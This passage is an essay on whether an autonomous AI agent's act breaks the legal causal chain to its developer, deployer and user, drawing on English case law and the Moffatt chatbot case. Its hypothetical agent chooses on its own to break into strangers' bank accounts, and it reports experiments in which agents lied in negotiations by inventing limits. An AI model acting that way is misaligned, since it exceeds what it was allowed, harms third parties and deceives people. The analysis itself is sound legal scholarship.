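# Whether an autonomous AI system's act can break the causal chain to the people behind it

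## When a later person's act breaks a causal chain

An intervening act is a later act that comes between a person's conduct and some harm, and relieves that person of responsibility for the harm. Lawyers also call it a *novus actus interveniens* (Latin for "new intervening act") or a superseding cause. The usual metaphor is a chain that breaks when one person sets events going and someone else then freely chooses to do the damage. The harm would still not have happened without the first person, but no one may hold that person to account for it.

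An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses at least some of the means itself. Suppose an agent does damage that nobody told it to do. The people behind it are the developer who built it, the deployer who put it into service, and the user who gave it instructions. If a human had chosen to do the same damage, some of these people might have escaped responsibility. Whether they can escape it when an AI agent made the choice depends on why a human's choice can ever relieve people earlier in the causal chain of responsibility. Lawyers were still arguing about that in the UK Supreme Court in late 2026.

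### Being a cause and answering for it

Whether a later act breaks the causal chain can depend on the kind of responsibility at issue. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Civil liability concerns who must pay, usually under tort law, the law of wrongs between private parties. Criminal liability concerns whom the state may punish, and the prosecution must prove its case, including causation, beyond reasonable doubt.

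The right idea of causation may also depend on the purpose of liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes one view on which criminal law exists to punish people who culpably cause harm, and tort law exists to make them compensate their victims, so a court has to find out who really caused what. Writers in law and economics think instead that liability exists to give people incentives to avoid harm efficiently, and that for this purpose a "cause" may be no more than whatever made the harm more probable.

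Courts also split causation into two steps. The first is to identify but-for causes, which are things without which the harm would not have happened. This test alone includes far too much. To use two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, oxygen in the air over England and timber in Scotland were probably both necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but nobody would call either one the cause. The test also occasionally leaves out a cause. If two people carelessly start fires, each big enough to burn down a house, and the fires merge and destroy it, neither fire was necessary, yet courts hold both people liable.

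Courts therefore take a second step and ask whether the but-for cause is also a legal cause (or proximate cause), meaning one they treat as close enough to the harm to ground liability. "Close enough" has no precise definition. Judges say that the cause must not be too remote, that the route from cause to harm must not be too freakish, or that the harm must not be a mere coincidence. They use these phrases as if they meant the same thing, but the decided cases show that they don't. Theorists disagree about whether closeness is a fact about the world or a policy judgment.

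Some patterns are still stable. A victim's hidden frailty does not help the defendant, who must take the victim as he finds him. A later natural event breaks the chain only if it is freakishly large, but an ordinary human choice, such as a decision to steal or take a drug, can break it and end the first person's responsibility. The law therefore gives human choices a status that it does not give natural events, and the dispute is about what explains the difference.

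### Free, deliberate and informed

The best-known answer comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under the formula that English judges took from its second edition, a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, provided that the second person intends to exploit the situation the first created and is "not acting in concert with him".

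An act done under pressure is not "free." Glanville Williams, the criminal lawyer who built most on the formula, meant the act of someone old enough to be held responsible and of sound mind, who was not intimidated or under stress caused by the defendant's own conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of Anglo-American law adds that natural necessity and the pull of a legal duty also make an act unfree for this purpose.

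"Deliberate" excludes reflexes and slips. According to the same survey, the later actor must be highly culpable for the harm, usually because he caused it on purpose and sometimes because he was reckless. Carelessness is not enough. "Informed" means that the later actor knows what he is doing. A waiter who unknowingly serves a poisoned drink, whom lawyers call an innocent agent, does not relieve the poisoner of responsibility.

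The clause about exploiting the situation describes someone who finds an opportunity and uses it for their own ends. The authorities differ slightly on how much the first person can influence that choice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the later actor must act independently of any motive that the defendant supplied. Williams was more lenient toward the first person. On his account, the choice still belongs to the person who makes it, even if someone else urged them to act, told them it would benefit them, or told them it was their duty. The difference matters a good deal for anyone who acts because somebody asked, but hardly at all for a thief who happens on an open door.

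The clause about acting in concert stops partners in crime from using one another as excuses. If two people plan a burglary and only one of them climbs through the window, the other cannot say that the climber's free choice broke the chain. Courts hold the one outside responsible through complicity, the rules that make a person who aids, abets, counsels or procures someone else's crime answer for it too. As du Bois-Pedain explains in *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), Williams thought complicity filled a gap left by the causal rule. On his view, the last person to choose freely caused the harm and the helper did not, but courts can still hold the helper responsible through complicity. Complicity covers only certain kinds of help or encouragement, and it applies only if there is a crime to be complicit in.

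*R v Kennedy (No 2)*, decided in 2007 by the House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, shows both the rule and its narrow scope. Kennedy supplied heroin to an adult who injected himself with it and died. The House held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely and voluntarily takes the drug. Lord Bingham's reasoning, which the Court of Appeal quoted at length in *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), begins from the criminal law's general assumption that people have free will. There are exceptions for the young and the vulnerable, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake, but the prosecution relied on none of them. Kennedy could not be an accomplice either, because the dead man committed no crime by injecting himself.

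Lord Bingham also warned that causation is "not a single, unvarying concept", so *Kennedy*, a manslaughter case, may not apply to a claim for damages.

Williams's reason for giving the injector's choice so much weight, in the 1989 article "Finis for Novus Actus?", was that an informed adult's choice starts a new chain of causation, whatever came before it. On this view, persuasion may make an act much more likely, but it does not cause the act in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. Williams accepted that human behaviour has causes and that judges may consider them in sentencing. What Williams called the "autonomy doctrine" is a rule for assigning responsibility, not a scientific theory. It rests on the idea, from the philosophy of action, that if B's own will governs what B does, the act is B's doing and so cannot also be A's.

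The rule is attractive because it treats the drug user as responsible for his own choices and sets a firm limit on how far criminal liability can spread from an act. Without some such limit, anyone who sells, lends, teaches or suggests something would have to worry about what other people might later choose to do with it.

### The foreseeability test

On the rival test, a later act breaks the chain only if the first person could not reasonably have foreseen an act of that kind. How freely the second person acted matters little. In a broader version, courts ask only whether the first person could reasonably have foreseen the final harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two usual justifications. It is unfair to punish people, or make them pay, for harms they could not foresee, and it is pointless because a penalty for something unforeseeable cannot deter anyone.

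A decorator goes out for lunch and leaves a client's front door unlocked, and a thief walks in. The thief acts freely, deliberately and with full information. He exploits the opening the decorator left, but they have no shared plan. Under Hart and Honoré's formula, the decorator seems not to be responsible for the theft, though the formula concerns criminal responsibility and the word "normally" allows for exceptions. Under the foreseeability test, the decorator is likely to be responsible, because theft is an expected risk of leaving a door unlocked.

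American lawyers often ask more narrowly whether the later act was among the risks that made the first person's conduct negligent. The decorator was careless because a thief might come in, so the thief's coming in cannot be an excuse. This is one application of what theorists call the harm-within-the-risk test. A standard illustration is a can of nitroglycerin, an example that goes back to the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law. Dropping the can is negligent because it may explode. If it instead cuts a bystander's toe and the bystander bleeds to death, the death lies outside that risk.

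English judges have reasoned similarly, even about an offence that does not require bad driving. In *R v Hughes* (2013), an unlicensed and uninsured man was driving carefully and within the speed limit when another driver, overtired and high on heroin, swerved across the road, hit him and died. Although there would have been no collision if Hughes had stayed at home, the Supreme Court held that he had not "caused" the death, because nothing about the way he drove was open to criticism. Du Bois-Pedain draws the general principle that people answer for a harm only when their conduct in fact created the kind of risk that the rule they broke exists to prevent.

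The narrower form also avoids the criticism that plain foreseeability makes a court ask the same question twice. A person is careless because he ought to have foreseen the harm, so once the court has found him careless, it learns nothing by asking whether the harm was foreseeable. Under the narrower form, the court asks a separate question, whether the harm that happened matches the particular danger that made the conduct wrong.

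### Cases that fit badly

Du Bois-Pedain argues that Hart and Honoré's formula has never described very well what courts do, which makes it hard to defend simply as the law. In *R v Roberts* (1971) a young woman jumped from a moving car to get away from a man's sexual advances. In *R v Blaue* (1975) a woman with stab wounds refused, on religious grounds, a blood transfusion that would have saved her. Both attackers remained responsible for what followed. Yet the refusal in *Blaue* was about as free and deliberate as a decision can be, and it did not break the chain. In *Roberts* the judges said that the chain would have broken if the victim had done something "daft", but a daft act is a poor example of the informed choice that the formula requires. Du Bois-Pedain reads both rulings as resting on the rival test, which is whether the victim's reaction was foreseeable.

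The formula can accommodate these two cases. Both attackers had put their victims in a position where they had to react somehow, whereas nobody put pressure on the man in *Kennedy*, and du Bois-Pedain accepts that this may be the difference. But then *Kennedy* itself looks odd, because many philosophers treat a drug addict reaching for the next dose as the standard example of a person who is *not* free.

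Other cases in the critique vary in force. In one, a police officer fires at a suspect who is using a hostage as a shield, and kills the hostage. The suspect remains a cause of the death, though the officer's act was voluntary enough for a civil court to find negligence. In another, doctors treat a wounded man badly and he dies, and again the attacker usually remains responsible. Du Bois-Pedain finds it inconsistent to call the later act responsible in one court and unfree in another. That objection seems too hasty in the doctors' case, because their carelessness was not a deliberate choice to do harm and so would not meet the formula anyway. The officer's case is harder to answer. One can say that duty or danger made the shot unfree, but if every moral or professional obligation makes an act "involuntary", courts will soon be able to use the word to reach whatever result they need.

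*R v Wallace* (2018) is the most difficult of these cases. The defendant poured acid over her former lover as he slept, intending to disfigure him so badly that nobody else would want him. He survived, in constant pain, with wounds that would not heal and no prospect of improvement. He moved to Belgium, his home country, and asked for euthanasia, which is lawful there under certain conditions. His doctors found that he was of sound mind and that his request was voluntary, well considered and lasting, and they gave him a lethal injection. Prosecutors in England charged the defendant with murder.

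The victim's choice looks about as deliberate and well informed as a choice can be, and the doctors also acted calmly and with consideration. The trial judge accepted that the chain had broken, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. It treated the death as a suicide and sent the case to the jury to decide whether they were sure that, at the time of the attack, it was reasonably foreseeable that the victim would take his own life because of his injuries. The jury did not convict the attacker of murder but did convict her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, and the judge imposed a life sentence with a minimum of twelve years.

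The foreseeability test did not produce the murder conviction either, at least from that jury. Du Bois-Pedain thinks both tests miss what matters here, and turns to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, an early critic of Hart and Honoré. Feinberg saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another's voluntary act. In his view, whose act it is depends on how hard the first person had to push. If the slightest nudge was enough, the second person's own character explains most of the act, and the act is mostly theirs. If it took an overwhelming push to make them do something they would otherwise have resisted, the act also belongs to the first person, even though the second still chose to do it. The more predictable the behaviour, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal chain.

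"Expectable" here covers both what people generally do and any reaction, however strange, that this particular defendant expected because of something he knew about the other person. Someone who knowingly exploits a weakness therefore can't argue in his defence that the other person was easily driven to act. The man in *Wallace* was far from easily driven. He clung to life as long as he had any hope of recovery, and only the ruin of everything he had to live for led him to choose death. Du Bois-Pedain considers it as clear a case as one could find of a chain that did not break.

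Intention also helps keep the causal chain intact. Lawyers have an old saying that intended consequences are never too remote, even though wanting something to happen doesn't make it more foreseeable. Du Bois-Pedain's explanation is that the foreseeability requirement protects people who had no reason to hold back. Someone who could not have known that an act would lead to harm had no reason to refrain because of that harm, whereas someone trying to cause it already has reason enough to refrain. The principle has limits, however. A nephew who suggests a cruise to his rich uncle, hoping that the ship will sink, has not killed him if it does, because one cannot seriously see the suggestion as part of a project of killing.

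All of this gives better answers in the hard cases, I think most readers of *Wallace* would agree, but it gives them by degrees.

A jury would have to weigh how strong the push was, how predictable the response was and how fixed the purpose was, and two juries could weigh these differently. The Court of Appeal later summarised academic criticism of the ruling in *Wallace* itself, including Professor Simester's. The critics regard the autonomy principle as an important limit on criminal liability for acts that are not truly the defendant's own, and they think *Wallace* departed from *Kennedy* without authority to do so.

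### What "informed" requires

The courts considered how much the second person must know for their act to break the causal chain in the case of Benjamin Field, a student who persuaded Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, that he loved him. Field got Farquhar to change his will in Field's favour, secretly drugged him for months, and tried to make him believe that he was losing his mind. Farquhar died in October 2015, aged 69, after drinking whisky on top of Dalmane, a sedative prescribed for his insomnia. A jury convicted Field of murder in 2019.

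Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and chose to drink it. The trial judge nevertheless told the jury that they could treat Field's giving him the drink as a cause of death, unless Farquhar knew that Field meant it to kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021, comparing Farquhar to a weak swimmer who goes into the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him if he gets into difficulty. The friend then lets him drown. The swim was more dangerous than the swimmer knew. The judges reasoned that Farquhar likewise believed he was drinking with someone who would look after him.

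Du Bois-Pedain found the analogy weak at the time, since people don't usually drink in company in order to have a rescuer at hand, and a companion's hidden motive does not turn whisky into something else. In April 2026 a differently composed Court of Appeal took much the same view and quashed the conviction. It found no evidence that Farquhar thought the whisky put him in any danger, or that his decision was related to what Field might do in an emergency. On the whisky, Field was in the same legal position as the supplier in *Kennedy*. The court also quashed the conviction because the trial judge had never asked the jury to decide whether Farquhar's choice was free, deliberate and informed, and had left them free to convict on the basis of smothering, for which there was too little evidence.

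The judgment also describes a case in which the choice would have been uninformed. If Field had secretly given Farquhar the Dalmane, intending him to drink on top of it and die, Farquhar would not have decided to take the sedative. His decision to drink would not have been fully informed either, because the hidden drug would have made the whisky much more dangerous. The judges said that this would be a perfectly straightforward murder charge. Whether a choice is informed therefore depends on whether the person knows what they are doing and how dangerous it is. Somebody else's reason for wanting it done matters only if it changes one of those things, as it did for the swimmer.

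The court ordered a retrial and, unusually, itself gave the prosecution leave to appeal, partly because prosecutors had begun to bring homicide charges over suicides that followed long domestic abuse. In *R v Field* (2026), the UK Supreme Court considered, among other questions, whether to reconsider *Kennedy*. The justices declined, holding unanimously that *Kennedy* remains good law and that a supplier's secret wish to kill does not by itself make a decision to drink or take a drug uninformed, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. Field now faces the retrial, according to Maskery's *Benjamin Field to face retrial for murder of Peter Farquhar*.

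Du Bois-Pedain doubted the 2021 court's reasoning but defended its result, arguing that on Feinberg's approach, months of manipulation made Farquhar's drinking partly Field's act. The English courts have now taken the opposite view for adults who knowingly take a drink or a drug. One can accept the ruling on "informed" and still think Field morally responsible for the death.

### Three cases with an AI agent

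The discussion below uses three cases, adapted from experiments on how people assign blame, in which an AI agent takes the last step before the harm. In case A, a user orders the agent to break into other people's bank accounts, and it does. In case B, the user asks the agent only to get some money, and the agent chooses to do so by breaking into the accounts. In case C, nobody asks the agent for money, and it chooses both the goal and the means.

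If the agent were a human being, the two tests would give fairly clear answers. In case A, a hacker who breaks into the accounts on the user's orders is acting in concert with the user, so the user is responsible for the theft as an accomplice. The user could also foresee the theft, having ordered it. In case B, an assistant who hears "get me some money" and decides to rob strangers has made a free, deliberate and informed choice with no shared plan behind it, so on Hart and Honoré's test only the assistant is responsible for the crime. On the foreseeability test, the user's responsibility depends on what the user had reason to expect, and a user has more reason to expect a crime from a man with three convictions for computer fraud than from a timid bookkeeper. In case C, the assistant acts entirely on his own account, and people further back, such as whoever trained or recommended him, can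 be responsible only if they had reason to expect something of the kind.

The foreseeability test applies fairly easily to an AI system. A court can ask whether a developer, deployer or user should have expected a break-in without first deciding what sort of thing an AI agent is, just as it can ask whether a builder should have expected a flood. Hart and Honoré's terms are harder to apply. It is far from obvious that a system is "free" when its developer trained its dispositions, or that it knows what it is doing in the way Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky. Any motives it has came from its training and instructions, and on the stricter reading of the rule, an actor whose motive came from the defendant cannot break the causal chain to that defendant.

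But if a court did accept an agent's act as free, deliberate and informed, while the agent remained incapable of committing a crime, the user in case A would have a defence. The agent's choice would have started a new causal chain, and there would be no crime for the user to assist. Kennedy escaped liability in the same way. Hardly anyone would accept that result for a person who ordered a bank theft, and the quickest way to avoid it is to deny that the agent is a second person.

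## The view that an AI system is an instrument of the people who use it

On the instrument view, an AI system's act cannot break the causal chain to the people behind it, because only a person can take over responsibility from another person, and an AI system is not a person. Whatever the system does is therefore part of how those people acted, much as the swing of a crowbar is part of what a burglar does.

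The premise about persons fits the reasons courts give for letting a human choice break the chain. Convicting the supplier in *Kennedy* would have meant treating the dead man's own decision as something the supplier did to him. Holding a user responsible for an AI agent's act doesn't disrespect anyone in this way, unless the agent itself is owed that kind of respect. A person's choice can break the chain even when there is no one else to punish, as in *Kennedy*, where nobody was guilty of killing the man.

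Current law clearly supports the view that an AI system is an instrument. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes an AI system as legally no different from any other property. It has no rights or duties, and nobody can sue it, just as someone harmed by an animal sues the owner and not the animal. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) adds that courts in contract cases are reluctant to treat an AI system as an intervening cause. They treat it as an instrument through which a company performs or breaches its contract.

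These premises do not quite establish the conclusion, because a freak storm is not a person either, and it can still break a causal chain. Anyone who holds the instrument view has to explain why an AI agent's surprising act is more like the swing of a crowbar than a storm.

### Johnson and Bryson

The philosopher Deborah Johnson's explanation, in *Computer systems* (2006), is that people deliberately design computers and other people deliberately use them, whereas nobody designs a storm. Much of the paper concerns why computers are not moral agents, and it starts from a standard account in the philosophy of action. On this account, a person's act is open to moral judgment when the person has beliefs, desires and an "intending to act", these mental states cause outward behaviour, and the behaviour affects someone whom it can help or harm. Johnson grants that a computer can plausibly meet all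 of these conditions except the one about mental states.

In Johnson's argument, the intention to act matters most. John and Jack may have the same beliefs about Mary, the same wish to stop her from doing something terrible and a gun within reach, yet only John picks it up and fires. Johnson attributes the difference to human freedom, which Johnson admits is "somewhat mysterious". Some computer systems also behave in ways their programmers cannot predict, but Johnson replies that we can't know whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters for morality. That is a good reason to hesitate before calling a computer a moral agent, but it is weak support for Johnson's stronger conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, because if we can't know whether the resemblance exists, we can't rule it out.

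Johnson's argument about causation begins with a landmine that soldiers bury during a war. Years later, a child steps on it and dies. Neither the designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded, whereas no one's intentions explain a falling rock. In Johnson's harder example, a program searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm, a piece of malicious software, in each one. It learns as it goes, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson argues that designer, program and user still "acted as one", because the program learns in the way its designer set it up to learn.

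The worm example is easier than it looks because the user wanted to infect other people's computers and was surprised only by the technique. It is a version of case A, where the user orders the break-in and leaves the details to the agent. In case B, the user wants money and does not expect a break-in. Johnson also holds that the designer and the user can both be judged morally, but gives no rule for dividing the blame between them.

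In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers compare computer programs to lawyers and stockbrokers, who pursue a client's interests instead of their own and have some freedom in how they do it. This comparison suits case B better, but it creates a problem for the instrument view. If a stockbroker commits fraud to please a client who never asked for it, the client is not guilty of the fraud. A client can also sue a careless broker, as Johnson and Powers point out, while the user of a program can sue only the people who made or supplied it.

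In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) similarly argues that responsibility for what a robot does should work as it does for any other tool, because people decide a robot's goals, either directly or by deciding how it learns. By "slaves" Bryson means servants that people own, and the argument depends on robots not being people. The operator of a tool is normally at fault for the damage it does, but can sue the manufacturer if the tool malfunctioned because it was badly made.

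Bryson worries most about letting people blame the machine. An unstaffed railway station, for example, works well enough until a train misses its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. The railway company now owes its passengers only what a machine can do, and the company chose how much to spend on that machine. If it could also blame the robot, it would have even less reason to take care.

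In a later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson argues that societies must decide whether an AI system is a moral agent and cannot discover the answer, because they construct both their machines and their ethical systems. This makes Bryson's version sturdier than Johnson's, since evidence that a system had something like intentions would not refute it. But Bryson's argument concerns which rule would have good effects, so someone could accept it as a reason to make companies pay and still doubt that a particular user deserves blame.

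Bryson also suggests thinking of a robot as an extension of its owner, like an extra limb or a better memory, provided that its only goals are those it takes from the owner. This condition holds fairly well in case A. In case C, the agent picks both the goal and the means, so it is not an extension of the user, and the developer is the only person whose instrument it could be.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

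The instrument view has already prevailed in a small and widely reported civil case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on the same website, which said that the airline did not accept such requests after travel.

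Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid $794.98 to fly out and $845.38 to fly back, and applied for the refund within a week of the first booking. In the months of emails that followed, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called that "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" phrase is Rivers's summary of the argument, but later accounts often attribute it to the airline. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill to ban the defence that an AI system acted autonomously,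 quotes a news report that does this.

Rivers answered that a chatbot, though interactive, is still just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site, whether it appears on a fixed page or comes from a chatbot. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, nor had it explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another or check one against the other. Moffatt had therefore proved negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false or misleading information to someone who reasonably relies on it and is harmed as a result.

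Moffatt had asked for $880, but Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages because even the reduced fares would have included taxes and airport charges. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02 in total.

The ruling is sensible, but it does not settle much about autonomous agents. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and neither side gave the tribunal any evidence about how the chatbot worked. Air Canada's argument would also have failed if a human employee had given the information, since a company is usually liable for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. The chatbot only gave wrong information in the airline's name, on a subject the airline had set it up to discuss. The tribunal did not have to decide whether the airline would be liable if the chatbot had done something Air Canada never meant it to do.

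### Innocent agency

Criminal courts have long been able to treat even a human being as an instrument. Suppose a woman sends a small boy into a shop to fill a bag with watches. The boy carries out the physical act of theft, but he is too young to be guilty of a crime. He is the innocent agent of the woman, who has the dishonest intention that theft requires, though she never enters the shop. According to *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law*, the court disregards his part and treats her as the principal, the person who committed the theft, rather than as someone who helped with it.

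The same reasoning applies if the agent is insane, or is a competent adult who doesn't know what is going on. A postman who unknowingly delivers a letter bomb is an innocent agent. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an article in the Australian barristers' journal *Bar News*, gives another example, an airline that unknowingly carries a smuggler's drugs.

Complicity does not cover these cases, because the boy and the postman have committed no crime. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, stressed that the person behind an innocent agent is not an accessory to the agent's "noncrime". Under innocent agency, a user who orders an AI agent to steal also cannot escape liability by pointing out that the agent committed no crime.

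The doctrine of innocent agency has its own limits, however. *Participating in Crime* (2007), by the Law Commission, the body that recommends reforms to English law, proposed replacing the judge-made doctrine with a statutory one. A person would be liable as a principal for *intentionally* causing an innocent agent to do what the offence forbids. The older doctrine's idea of an agent includes a similar restriction. If a woman sends a boy into a shop to buy milk and he steals a watch because he likes it, he is not her instrument, because she never wanted him to steal it.

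In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy applied innocent agency to machines under the name "perpetration-via-another". According to Bar News, under this model the AI system is regarded as a "mere innocent agent" with no human attributes. The human who used it is the criminal. The article describes two other models. Under the "natural-probable-consequence" model, a person may be liable for an offence that they did not plan but that was a likely result of their actions. Under the "direct liability" model, the AI system itself is the offender.

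Hallevy evidently did not expect the innocent-agent model to cover everything. In another article, *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, he says that there was no real difference between a robot and a screwdriver as long as people used robots as mere tools, and that the trouble began when robots became thinking machines.

Courts invented the doctrine of innocent agency so that they could treat a person as if they were a tool. Nobody calls a crowbar a burglar's innocent agent, because nobody needs to explain why a crowbar isn't guilty. A lawyer who needs the doctrine for an AI system therefore partly concedes that the system is more like a person than a crowbar. For most purposes this doesn't change the result, but it does show where the comparison with ordinary tools becomes less convincing.

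### Ordering a break-in and asking for money

In case A, the user orders and intends the break-in, and the agent that carries it out cannot itself be guilty. A court can therefore disregard the agent's part and convict the user as the person who broke in. It doesn't matter that the agent decided which accounts to attack or how to get past the passwords, just as it doesn't matter that the boy in the shop decides which watches to take.

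In case A, the user would have been an accomplice if the hacker were human, but is the principal because the hacker is an AI system. The user is guilty either way, and is just as clearly responsible in civil law and ordinary morality, so the instrument view is very hard to fault in this case.

In case B, the user says only "get me some money". The innocent-agency argument fails here at two points. Computer break-in offences generally require the offender to know that the access is unauthorised, and this user didn't know there would be any access. The user also didn't direct the agent to break in. If a court disregards the agent's part, the user has only asked for money, which is not a crime. Innocent agency lets a court attribute one party's *conduct* to another who has the guilty mind, so it doesn't help when nobody has one.

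Mukherjee and Chang give a similar example from copyright law. A user asks an AI system for a comprehensive report on market trends, and the system sends out other programs that copy large amounts of protected material. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the user's lawful, general request is too remote from the copying to make the user a direct infringer, and that it doesn't show the knowledge required for liability for contributing to someone else's infringement. They conclude that the system's autonomy becomes a "shield" for the people around it. That is probably too strong as a general claim, since the result depends on what the user knew and could control, but it describes the user in case B who really had no idea.

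Many users will know more than that. Suppose the agent broke into accounts last month, and the user noticed, said nothing and asked for money again. Or suppose the user writes "get me some money, and don't tell me how". Gervais and Nay discuss the American criminal law doctrine of willful blindness, under which deliberately avoiding knowledge counts as having it. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft of a criminal code, a person counts as knowing a fact if they were aware of a high probability that it was true, unless they actually believed that it wasn't. Users like these are much closer to case A. The wording of the request may matter less than what the user had already seen the agent do.

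### When the tool chooses the means

The obvious objection to the instrument view is that a tool, such as a burglar's crowbar, doesn't choose what it is used for. In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) argues that the first fully autonomous machines "will not be tools" and may weaken or even defeat the idea that a machine is always somebody's agent, though Vladeck concedes that it is hard to think of a machine in any other way. Mukherjee and Chang argue that an AI agent fits neither of the two categories tort law uses, which are a tool with little autonomy under a person's control and a person with a great deal of autonomy who can answer for themselves.

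The objection needs refining, because innocent agents also make choices. The boy chooses the watches, and the postman chooses the route. The comparison is weaker when the agent chooses the wrongful act that someone must answer for, as the agent in case B does when it turns a lawful request into a theft. The more often AI agents do this, the less they resemble instruments of the people who gave them their goals. Gervais and Nay accept part of this point. They think a less capable AI system may properly count as an innocent agent when someone uses it to commit an offence, and they suggest restraint in using criminal law as agents become more autonomous.

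Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments on how AI agents pursue goals. In one, agents faced a series of failures and kept working towards the same objective, changing their strategy without human correction. In the other, agents negotiated with each other and sometimes lied, for example by inventing limits on what they could offer. This behaviour makes an agent less like a simple tool such as a crowbar, but Gervais and Nay still use the results against the people who deploy such systems, because anyone who knows about them has little reason to be surprised when an agent finds its own way around an obstacle.

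The best reply from those who see AI as an instrument is that using something unpredictable is a choice, and the person who makes that choice can be responsible for it. Johnson made a similar point about the worm, whose designer and user were "engaging in risky behavior" precisely because they did not know what the program would do. A developer who releases an agent without testing it, or a user who gives it access to the internet and a bank account and leaves it unsupervised, has taken a risk with other people's property. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also rejects the idea that unpredictability puts AI outside ordinary tort law. Courts already handle medical negligence cases in which nobody can be certain how the treatment affected the patient's recovery.

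How much the reply proves depends on what the person knew. They may have been negligent if they should have realised that the agent might do something of this kind, and reckless if they did realise it and went ahead anyway. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay expect it to become the more common charge in high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare, as evidence about how agents behave accumulates and it becomes harder to plead ignorance. They also suggest endangerment offences, which would punish someone for deploying a badly controlled system even if it did no harm.

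None of this makes the user in case B a thief. Knowing that an agent might do something unlawful is different from wanting it to, and proof of carelessness, even gross carelessness, does not establish an offence that requires intention. Johnson accepts the traditional principle that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee, but this is in tension with the paper's claim that ignorance of what the worm does "makes no difference". Ignorance can greatly affect what the designer and user have done wrong, even if it does not affect whether they are open to moral judgment.

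The reply also changes what the user is responsible for. In case A, the user commits the break-in, using an unusual tool. In case B, the user lets an unpredictable agent loose, and the break-in follows from that. The decorator who leaves a client's door unlocked is in much the same position. The decorator can be responsible for the theft without the thief being their instrument, and the user can be responsible for the AI agent's break-in in the same way, but only if they were at fault. If the user chose a well-tested agent, forbade it to break the law and had no reason to expect trouble, then the break-in was neither the user's act nor the result of the user's carelessness. The same may be true of the developer.

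## The view that AI autonomy can leave nobody responsible

Suppose the developer and the user in case B both took proper care, but the agent broke into the accounts anyway. If the agent can't answer for its own conduct either, nobody can. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that someone seemingly ought to answer for, even though nobody meets the conditions of responsibility.

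An ordinary intervening act shifts responsibility from one person to another. In *Kennedy*, the supplier was not responsible for the death because the man who injected himself was responsible for his own choice. Similarly, if a user tells a human assistant "get me some money" and the assistant robs strangers, the assistant is responsible instead of the user. In a gap, nobody is responsible, because the first person is no longer responsible and there is no second person to hold responsible instead.

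A gap also differs from bad luck such as a landslide, where nobody finds it odd that no one is responsible. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, draws this distinction using the idea of a "merely minimal agent", which can form beliefs, decide and act but can't be responsible for what it does. On his definition, a gap exists when nobody is responsible for what such an agent does, but a human who did the same thing would be. The break-in fits this definition, since a human who did it would be a thief. Himmelreich admits that the definition may cover too much, because animals are minimal agents too. Few people see a moral puzzle when a well-kept dog unexpectedly bites someone.

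### Matthias's argument from control

The classic argument comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control, and control requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things that learning machines do.
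3. It is therefore unjust to hold any person responsible for those things.

The conclusion that nothing is responsible also requires the premise that the machine itself cannot be held responsible. Matthias does not defend this premise, though later writers do.

Matthias explains control through how people already divide responsibility for ordinary machines. An operating manual lists what a device will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. For a candle, common knowledge serves as the manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

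Nobody can write a manual of this kind for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can truthfully say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover relied on what it had learned on Mars. In another example, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the apartment and injures a child.

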